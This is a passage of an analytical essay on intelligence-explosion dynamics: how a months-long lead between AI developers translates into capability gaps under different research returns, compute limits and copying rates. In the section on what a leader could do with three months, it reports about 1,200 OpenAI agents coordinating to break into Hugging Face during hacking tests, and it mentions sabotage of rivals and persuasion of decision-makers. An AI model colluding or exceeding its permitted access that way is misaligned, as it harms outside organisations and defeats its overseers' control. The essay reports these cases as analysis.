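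Kokotajlo's correction therefore holds up against the reader's objection where most progress is shared, but is much weaker where the leader makes most of its progress in-house. This is consistent with his own review, in which he thought that having 30% of the strategically relevant research happen inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

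The speed-up would also have to be very large. A three-month lead is worth 30 years of progress at the old pace only if progress becomes 120 times faster. Kokotajlo has since used similar numbers, arguing in the LessWrong comments on Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that a six-month lead, with everything going 100 times faster, should be like a 50-year lead in military technology. The essay's author estimates in the same comments that six months in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027* would be a gap of about a millionfold in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. That implies growth of about 28 log units a year, nearly three times the faster rate in the calculation above.

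### Where the assumptions can fail

The time lead stays fixed only if the follower repeats the leader's path at the leader's speed. Unequal compute is the most obvious reason it might not. A follower with fewer chips would take longer than the leader did to make each advance, and so fall further behind in time as well as in capability. The leader's progress can also help it make further progress. RAND, a US research organisation, models two economies competing over advanced AI, in which better technology leads to wider use and the leader learns from wider use how to improve the technology.

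Some followers never complete the path. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of that post, objected that a fixed delay doesn't describe this gap, because many countries have still not fully adopted electricity or computers. The post acknowledges that assuming a fixed delay is probably too optimistic. AI companies resemble one another much more than Britain and Mali do, but a follower that runs out of money or chips halfway could end up in a similar position.

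The derivation assumes that the follower discovers everything for itself, but copying the leader shortens the time lead and so shrinks the capability gap. Forethought finds this objection to its own argument fairly convincing. In an online post, Parker Whitfill gives an example in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train the next model and take the lead without developing the earlier models itself. This works only if the leader releases its best model and cannot stop rivals from using it this way. In the comments on Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo expects leaks to stay at human speed while research runs 100 times faster, but he accepts that copying could speed up almost as much as research if the followers had similarly capable AI.

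The size of the gap also depends on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of computer chess players, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same improvement is exponential. A fixed time lead between two chess programs would therefore correspond to a constant difference in Elo points and a constant ratio of strength. The ratio of their Elo ratings, however, would move closer to 1 as both programs improved, making the gap appear to close.

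The row for p = 0.5 in the table has the same ambiguity. The ratio between the two capabilities falls from 1.31 to 1.14, but the difference between them doubles over the same 23 months. Reliability can be even more misleading. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks goes ten times as long between failures as one that fails once in 100, yet their success rates are 99.9% and 99%. Whether that gap is large depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are.

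Measuring the gap in months of progress at the old pace avoids part of this problem. A 30-month lead places the leader's system at a particular date on the path that progress would have followed at that pace, and that date is the same on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. But nobody will observe this path once research has sped up, so its later dates have to be extrapolated.

Another solution is to measure software efficiency, as many recent models of automated research do. A ratio of 12 then means that the leader can run 12 times as much AI labour as the follower on the same chips. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because a company could also have its AI researchers work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that efficiency alone would be enough for every kind of work. Even with unlimited compute, today's methods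 might not produce a system that does well at tasks where nobody has a clear way to grade the result.

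## Whether automated research keeps accelerating, and where it stops

The size of the gap that a three-month lead becomes depends on the growth exponent p, and the examples so far used an assumed value for p. Economists can estimate it from how much effort past research took, but they have little data.

### Round the loop

If a developer's AI systems could do every part of AI research as well as its best people, its research staff would be as large as the number of copies it could run. Chan and colleagues estimate this number for OpenAI, which can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by 500,000 gives a staff of 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power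 to run than today's do. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The AI researchers then look for better software. If they find a way to run the same model on half the chips, the developer can run twice as many researchers on the hardware it already owns. They might also find a way to train a smarter model with the same compute, which would make each researcher better. Either way, the developer has more research labour without buying more chips, and it can put all of that labour to work on the next improvement.

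The next improvement may not come sooner than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first and a larger staff duplicates more of its own work. Chan and colleagues add that experiments need compute, models need training data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps just take time. If people still had to do even a tenth of the work at their old speed, AI could never make the whole process more than ten times as fast.

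### The condition for acceleration

Most models of the loop start from an equation that, as Ord explains, the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1 − β).

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Duplicated work pushes λ below 1. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

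In Jones's model, people supply the labour. Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, the amount of labour is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting E = kA into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β),

where c is another constant. This is the earlier growth equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate is cA^(λ − β), which rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β. In words, the extra labour has to help more than the shortage of easy ideas hurts.

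The *returns to research effort*, r, is the ratio λ/β. If research labour grows steadily, A eventually grows in proportion to E^(λ/β), so r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is 1, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce, which then completes the next, harder doubling in the same time as the last one.

The two quantities are related by p = 1 + β(r − 1). They cross 1 together but can differ widely elsewhere. They are easy to confuse because Ord writes r for the growth exponent, which is p here, while Chan and colleagues write r for λ/β.

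### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first doubling of A also takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else holds the research back.

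The 90% credible intervals around the three estimates run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last one rules out an r below 1, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each field, so their estimates depend on where they drew the field's boundaries. They also had to use data from a period in which compute was growing quickly. Some ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly at large scale, so some of the progress credited to research probably came from added compute. That would make r too high. Leaving out improvements that developers make after the main training run would make it too low. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments.

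The average λ of 1.40 is also strange. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the speedup at two times or less.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a median r of 1.2 by a different method. It starts with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. It doubles this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces smarter models, then raises it to 4 to include gains from later stages of training and from better tools. It then cuts the figure to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing in its scenario, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get larger machines, which help them find new ideas, and to 1.2 because the best ideas will be scarcer by 2030. These adjustments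 are large and partly guesswork, and they leave the estimate just above the threshold, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The two sets of figures imply very different futures, even though their values of r, 1.2 and 1.39, look close. Forethought assumes a λ of 0.6 and halves its effect because it treats labour and compute for experiments as two equally important inputs to research. The table shows how long the pace of progress would take to rise tenfold if r stayed constant and the first doubling took 4.5 months.

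| Figures used | λ | β | r | p | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| The same r with a λ of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 1.17 | 89% | 3 years |
| Forethought's medians | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 97% | 10 years |

The middle row has the same r as the top row but takes twice as long. A forecaster who knows only r can tell whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

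Forethought nevertheless expects fast progress, because it includes an initial jump in speed. It imagines a developer replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and guesses that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The guess is based partly on a survey of five researchers. Their estimates of the total speed-up imply software progress about ten times as fast, while their separate estimates for each source of speed-up imply 28 times. In Forethought's median case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump rather than later acceleration.

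Forethought then ran many simulations with values drawn from its ranges. It estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten will. A year of progress means the amount that better software and more compute together have recently produced in a year. The simulations hold compute fixed and assume that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe or legal.

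Forethought's figures for a shorter period are more useful for developers a few months apart. Forethought gives about a 40% chance that three years of progress will fit into four months. Progress would then be nine times as fast as before, so a three-month lead would equal 27 months of progress at the old pace. Forethought gives about a 10% chance that ten years of progress will fit into four months, in which case the same lead would equal seven and a half years.

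### The time each round takes

The research equation treats improvement as continuous, as if developers could use every gain in software immediately. In practice, developers work in rounds, designing a model, training it and then using it to develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. The continuous equation predicts that capability will reach infinity by a finite date whenever p is above 1, but Ord shows that whether this could happen depends on the generation time.

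If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how large the gains are. Reaching infinity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this kind in 1985. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given date.

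Ord finds that the size of each gain hardly matters for this. Small, shrinking gains are enough if they add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough, but even enormous gains are not enough if the rounds stay the same length.

When p is 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The version with rounds of fixed length instead gives doubly exponential growth, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, like the earlier equation dA/dt = A log(A). Ord expects this intermediate kind of growth by default once a model takes rounds into account. A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that growth will reach infinity. For example, a system that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued that pattern, would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

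The generation time also affects how many models behind a follower is for a given time lag. If a round takes three months, a follower three months behind is one model behind. If both developers cut their rounds to a week, the same three-month lag puts the follower 13 models behind.

Training time is the most obvious limit on how short a round can get. Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. At ten times today's rate of progress, software efficiency would double about every two weeks, or six or seven times during one such run. Each new model would then have to improve on the last roughly a hundredfold, or developers would need shorter runs or ways to keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

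A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can split the gain between finishing sooner and making the model smarter, but more of one leaves less for the other. Forethought tried a version of its model in which some of the software progress goes into faster training, and its broad conclusion held. Forethought's earlier paper, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the underlying argument that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Nobody has direct evidence of how far developers could shorten their training runs.

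Ord doubts that the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, could keep shrinking indefinitely. An AI agent can rewrite the program that gives it its tools and instructions in seconds, but that program is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and the gains soon run out. Redesigning the main training process takes months, and replacing the current machines for making chips takes decades. If the generation time stopped shrinking and each round improved the systems by the same percentage, growth would become a very fast exponential, and the ratio between leader and follower would stop rising.

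### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research, each increase in capability adds less speed than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

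Two of these reasons concern the present and could stop being true. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains from automation are still below the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are approaching it. They extend the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and suggest that it could handle AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. On acceleration, the evaluation organisation METR has since found that the pace of research progress at Anthropic roughly doubled after October 2025, although *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish much of the data.

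Rising costs are weaker evidence for Naam's conclusion than they seem. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found each unit of AI progress getting more expensive, and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. But the research equation already includes this, since β is above zero whenever ideas get harder to find. An explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β. Even with r at 1.4, well above the threshold, each doubling of software takes 64% more cumulative research effort than the one before. So while people supply most of the labour, research costs should rise steeply whether or not an explosion is coming. They would support Naam's conclusion only if they rose by more than 100% for each doubling of software.

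Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises a different objection. It argues that the more agents and compute a developer applies to a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets. In the equation, λ would then fall as the workforce grows, which lowers r. I find this objection harder to answer than the one about costs. No one has observed 20 million researchers working on the same problem, and Chan and colleagues concede that the equation may not hold for so much labour. Economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

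The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is much more optimistic about automated researchers and expects them to fit a great deal of progress into a single year. Smith quotes his main reason, which is that AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, AI systems can practise on problems with checkable answers, and persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a lot. In mathematics, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems in about three years. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI will stay limited to short research tasks. It is a weaker guide to speed, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, but testing whether a training method works at full scale may require a full training run.

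According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two METR researchers, the most uncertain part of the self-improvement loop is how much faster algorithms improve when the AI doing the research gets better. The two researchers considered several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the compute constraint at four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The METR researchers did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they call their own numerical estimates "very loose".

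Well-informed people still give quite different odds of an intelligence explosion because there is so little evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked the AI researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo how likely it is that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that an explosion is about to start, but it is less informative about what would happen after full automation, when a short lead could turn into a large gap.

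### The ceiling

Any acceleration must eventually end, because no software can get unlimited intelligence out of a fixed set of chips. Forethought guesses that, when full automation arrives, software will be 6 to 16 factors of ten below its limit. The first two to six of these would make AI training as efficient as human learning. The rest would come from advantages over the human brain, such as better teaching material, far more material than anyone could study in a lifetime, and AI systems that share what they know directly instead of through language. Forethought considers this estimate an especially uncertain part of its model.

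In that model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. The ratio between leader and follower depends on the leader's recent growth, so it peaks soon after the leader's growth rate does. In Forethought's median case, the ratio would therefore start to fall while most of the improvement was still to come. If r starts at 2.4, the slowdown begins after 58% of the doublings.

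If capability follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's shrinks as they approach a shared ceiling. Suppose both developers grow at ten log units a year while they are far below the ceiling, and the follower is three months behind. The leader's system starts out 12 times as capable as the follower's. When the leader is halfway to the ceiling, the follower is at 8% of it, and the ratio has dropped to 6.6. Three months later the leader is at 92% and the follower at 50%. After another three months they are at 99% and 92%. If growth instead continued at full speed until each developer hit the ceiling, the gap would be largest when the leader arrived and would disappear three months later.

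The follower catches up only if both developers face the same ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings well short of the limits of intelligence, including the best that a given type of chip, kind of algorithm or the available training data can support. An explosion might also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Two developers with different methods or data could therefore level off at different capabilities, and the gap would remain. Or the leader could use its extra months at the ceiling to find a new kind of algorithm and start improving again.

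### What a leader could do with three months

A developer with a three-month lead has any particular capability to itself for at most three months. What it can achieve in that time depends on how much of the work is digital.

Attacking computer networks doesn't require a factory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking separate hacking tests coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defenders can use AI too, so attack and defence might speed up together. But an organisation run by people may still take weeks to approve and install a fix that its AI wrote in an hour. Another worry, raised by Chan and colleagues, is that people with private access to the best systems could use them to persuade important decision-makers.

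Physical projects are much slower. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because someone still has to run experiments, arrange supplies of unusual materials and comply with regulations. Suppose the leader's AI designs a weapon that takes two years to build, and the follower's AI produces an equally good design three months later. If each starts building as soon as it has a design, the leader's weapon will be ready only three months before the follower's, even though the leader's AI was far more capable when the leader started building. For anything that has to be built, how many months ahead the leader is matters more than the size of the capability gap.

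The follower closes the gap on schedule only if nobody stops it. A leader could use its three-month lead to sabotage the follower's training runs, or to persuade a government to restrict all other developers. Rivals that expected this might act first, and Chan and colleagues list pre-emptive attacks among the dangers of an explosion.

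## What compute limits do to the gap

Compute could either keep the capability gap small or open a new one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. If every developer ran short of any of these, progress would slow, and a three-month lead would mean a smaller gap in capability. But if one developer had more chips than an equally capable rival, it could progress faster and open a gap.

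### When experiments hold research back

The research equation in the last section has labour as its only input. Whitfill and Wu replace labour with a mix of labour and research compute, and try to measure how well one can substitute for the other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are.

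The limit that compute puts on research effort depends heavily on σ. If labour and compute start out equally important, unlimited labour would raise research effort by 8% when σ is 0.1, double it when σ is 0.5, and multiply it by 16 when σ is 0.8. In all three cases, software alone could produce endless acceleration only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible. But the gap could still become very large without endless acceleration. If progress is proportional to effort, a 16-fold speed-up would make a three-month lead worth four years of progress at the old pace.

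Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This gives a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

The answer reverses if research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computation got cheaper. Companies that spend a rising share of their budget on something as its price rises probably can't replace it with something else. Under this assumption, the estimated σ is −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, and software alone could not produce an explosion.

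Both estimates are fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. For the −0.10, they had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, which was the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

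Automation itself now provides some evidence. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that extra AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, although compute has grown no faster than before (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). In the calculation above, a doubling would be impossible with a σ of 0.1 and would require unlimited labour with a σ of 0.5, so the severe version of the bottleneck looks wrong. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will start to limit progress later. He also thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, and that part is not evidence about σ.

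### How much small experiments can show

If a developer can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, it can run a thousand times as many. This doesn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, because the number of experiments is larger but still fixed. As the number of AI researchers keeps growing, research effort still reaches a ceiling. To avoid this ceiling, the researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn the same things from ever smaller experiments.

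People have made large improvements of this kind for some decisions. Developers often choose between sets of training data by training a small model on each and comparing benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) instead measures how well the small models predict each word of an expert's written solution. A model too weak to solve a problem can still assign a higher or lower probability to the expert's next step. This measure led to equally good choices with roughly 10,000 times less compute.

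*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for research on model design. Lourie and colleagues trained models as small as four million parameters, which takes under an hour on one chip, and varied training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no regular relationship between size and performance when they tried four settings per model size, but with 256 they found an accurate one that carried over to models of 268 million parameters. Earlier researchers who concluded that small models are unreliable guides to large ones had apparently tuned their small models too little. AI agents could do the more thorough tuning with little compute.

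Still, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 10,000 times larger than the largest of those models. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate a model's performance, and that research on training data probably needs other techniques. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. It also notes that small experiments alone can't establish that they predict large ones, so developers would still need some large runs, though perhaps far fewer.

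### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced in language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

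They then extrapolated to the amount of training compute on the 2023 trend for notable models, which is lower than the trend for the very best ones. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM. Switching to transformers and better balancing model size with training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with very little compute, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

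A follower with fewer chips may therefore get less out of an idea even after copying it perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues find that each year the efficiency gain over the LSTM grew by about 63% while training budgets grew about fourfold. At that rate, a developer with three times its rival's training budget would get about one and a half times as large a gain from the same switch away from the LSTM. The extra advantage is modest among the leading companies but very large over a university laboratory.

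Such methods have less clear implications for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the same figures, training efficiency doubled about every seven months as budgets grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at one small, fixed budget. That suggests slower progress once compute stops growing. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may make new methods worth finding. An explosion that began with far more compute than past researchers had could then lead to the discovery of many methods that nobody has been able to test.

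This evidence comes from tiny models. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute and did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. AI systems have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data would explain that more easily. If AI researchers can keep producing better data with the same chips, compute would limit progress less than the history of the transformer suggests.

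### Level today, behind tomorrow

Suppose a follower matches the leader today but has fewer chips, and so progresses 20% more slowly from any given level. It takes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as long as the leader to make the same progress. It therefore needs 15 months to get where the leader got in 12, which puts it three months behind.

More generally, if the follower moves at a fraction v of the leader's speed, its lag at a level that took the leader a time s to reach is

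lag = s(1/v − 1).

The lag keeps growing as long as the speeds differ, whether progress is accelerating or slowing down. If the leader's capability at time t is A(t), the follower's is A(vt), where v is the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's. The lag is therefore (1 − v)t, and the growth exponent p affects only the size of the capability gap.

If p is 1.5 and the leader starts two years from the model's blow-up, as in the earlier table, the follower that starts level but is 20% slower trails by a factor of 2.6 after 18 months and 31 after 23 months. A rival that is as fast as the leader but starts three months behind trails by less, a factor of 2.25 after 18 months and 16 after 23 months.

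Unequal speed can also reverse a lead. Suppose the follower needs three months to reach the leader's present level, but has more chips, so the leader moves at only 80% of the follower's speed. The follower catches up after 15 months, which is too late if the explosion is over in six.

Developers at the same level today may progress at different speeds once AI research is automated. Any forecast that the race will stay close therefore also depends on their speeds being similar, and their present scores are weak evidence of that.

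### Why chips may matter more after automation

While people do the research, a company short of chips can compensate by hiring better researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's main model, doubling both labour and research compute doubles research effort, while doubling compute alone increases it by less. After full automation, chips also supply the labour, because they determine how many AI researchers a developer can run.

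The size of the change depends on λ, which measures how much extra effort speeds up research. With Forethought's value of 0.6, and labour and compute equally important, doubling a developer's research chips makes progress 23% faster before automation and 52% faster afterwards. The 52% figure is the same for any σ, so a shortage of experiments would not reduce the advantage of having more chips, though it would weaken the loop in which software improves software.

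Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power. The last column of the table shows the result of applying a λ of 0.6 to the central estimates, assuming full automation, equally good software and the same share of chips used for research.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 | 90% range | Implied research speed |
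|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 94% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 80% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 71% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 54% |

In the table, Anthropic has the 20% disadvantage calculated above, yet it kept level with OpenAI through most of 2026, so something other than chips must have helped. Automation would remove much of that advantage if it came from better human researchers, but Anthropic could keep it after research is automated if it came from better models or methods.

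The speeds are only illustrative, partly because developers divide their chips differently. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training. If that share was 60%, Anthropic's implied speed rises from 80% to 89% of OpenAI's.

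The totals are uncertain too. The main source for Anthropic's total is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, although it may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year. The totals can also change a lot in a year. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025, and Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold.

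Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do, and a colleague's count of chips gave 2.7 million. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used more than that. ChinaTalk estimates that only about 128,000 are reserved for training, shared among some 20 organisations. That figure involves a lot of guesswork, and may be too low because it allows little for experiments. Large, mostly American cloud companies also made about $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, against $57 billion by China's main internet platforms, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026).

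Chinese models nevertheless stayed about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025. If their developers had been even 20% slower and had discovered everything themselves, the lag would have grown by about three months a year. Copying, more efficient methods or both must have made up for much of their shortage of chips.

### Turning a software lead into more chips

A developer that gets ahead in software might make its lead last by using it to buy hardware. But a three-month lead would end before new data centres were ready, since building them and making the chips takes years. Rivals have also already contracted for much of the coming supply. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic alone had agreed to about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes'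 *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about $71 billion of Anthropic's obligations, mostly for computing, fall due in the 12 months after September. If AI research were fully automated in 2027, each developer would start with mostly chips it had ordered before anyone knew who would be ahead.

Developers can redirect or rent existing chips faster. OpenAI could roughly double its research compute by using chips that now serve customers, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for them. It could also rent more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the world had several times as many. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. But spare chips are getting scarce, because Epoch AI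 estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing only three- to fourfold.

Google has the largest reserve of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits it with about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and three times what DeepMind uses. Much of the rest serves Google's other businesses or its cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google could in principle move chips from Anthropic to DeepMind, as far as its contracts allow, which would speed up its own laboratory and slow down a rival.

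If a leader manages to double its research chips and becomes 52% faster as a result, its time lead grows by about half a month every month. If the follower doubles its own chips three months later, a lead that began at three months returns to three months. But the follower may not be able to double its chips, because a chip, unlike an idea, can't be used by two developers at once.

In a fast intelligence explosion, buying more chips would add little to the leader's advantage. If software improved by ten natural log units a year, a three-month lead would let the leader run 12 times as many AI researchers per chip, and no developer could rent 12 times its present fleet in three months. In a slow explosion, the leader would have time to buy chips, but so would its rivals, and the developers with the largest existing orders could get theirs first.

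## Whether rivals can still copy quickly

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones but have stayed within months of them, and copying is probably part of the reason. A follower that copies doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research, so it can stay close even if it would fall behind on its own. How much copying helps after AI research is automated depends on whether copying speeds up along with research.

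### A model of catching up

Let x be the log gap between two developers, meaning the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. The leader's *unshared advantage*, a, is how much faster the leader would grow than the follower if the follower copied nothing. This advantage widens the gap. Diffusion narrows it, and works faster when there is more to copy. A simple way to write this is

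dx/dt = a − cx,

where c is the *catch-up rate*, the share of the gap that diffusion would close per year at its current pace. It can be above 1. When c is 2, diffusion alone would halve the log gap about every four months. Discoveries that everyone shares, like the wind in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars, speed up both developers equally and leave a unchanged.

The gap stops changing when the two effects cancel, at x = a/c. If the leader grows at g log units a year, the follower is then a/(cg) years behind.

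Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader's capability grows by one log unit a year, a is 0.4 and c is 2. The log gap settles at 0.2, so the leader's system is 1.22 times as capable as the follower's and the lag is 2.4 months. At that gap, the follower also grows by one log unit a year, 0.6 from its own research and 0.4 from copying.

If automation makes both developers' research ten times as fast, the leader grows by ten log units per year and *a* rises to 4. The result then depends on what happens to *c*.

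| Research speed | Copying speed | Catch-up rate c | Capability ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 2 | 1.22 | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | Half | 1 | 55 | 4.8 months |
| 10 times | As before | 2 | 7.4 | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 6 | 1.9 | 24 days |
| 10 times | 10 times | 20 | 1.22 | 7 days |

If copying stays as fast as before, the time lead stays at 2.4 months and the capability gap becomes large. If copying speeds up as much as research, the capability gap stays small and the time lead shrinks to a week. People can therefore agree about everything in the top row and still disagree about whether the race will stay close or one developer will pull away, because they disagree about whether copying will speed up as much as research.

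The gap also takes time to reach its new level. If c is 2, the ratio would be about 2.5 three months after the speed-up, 3.8 after six months and 5.8 after a year. A short explosion could end before the gap reaches its full size.

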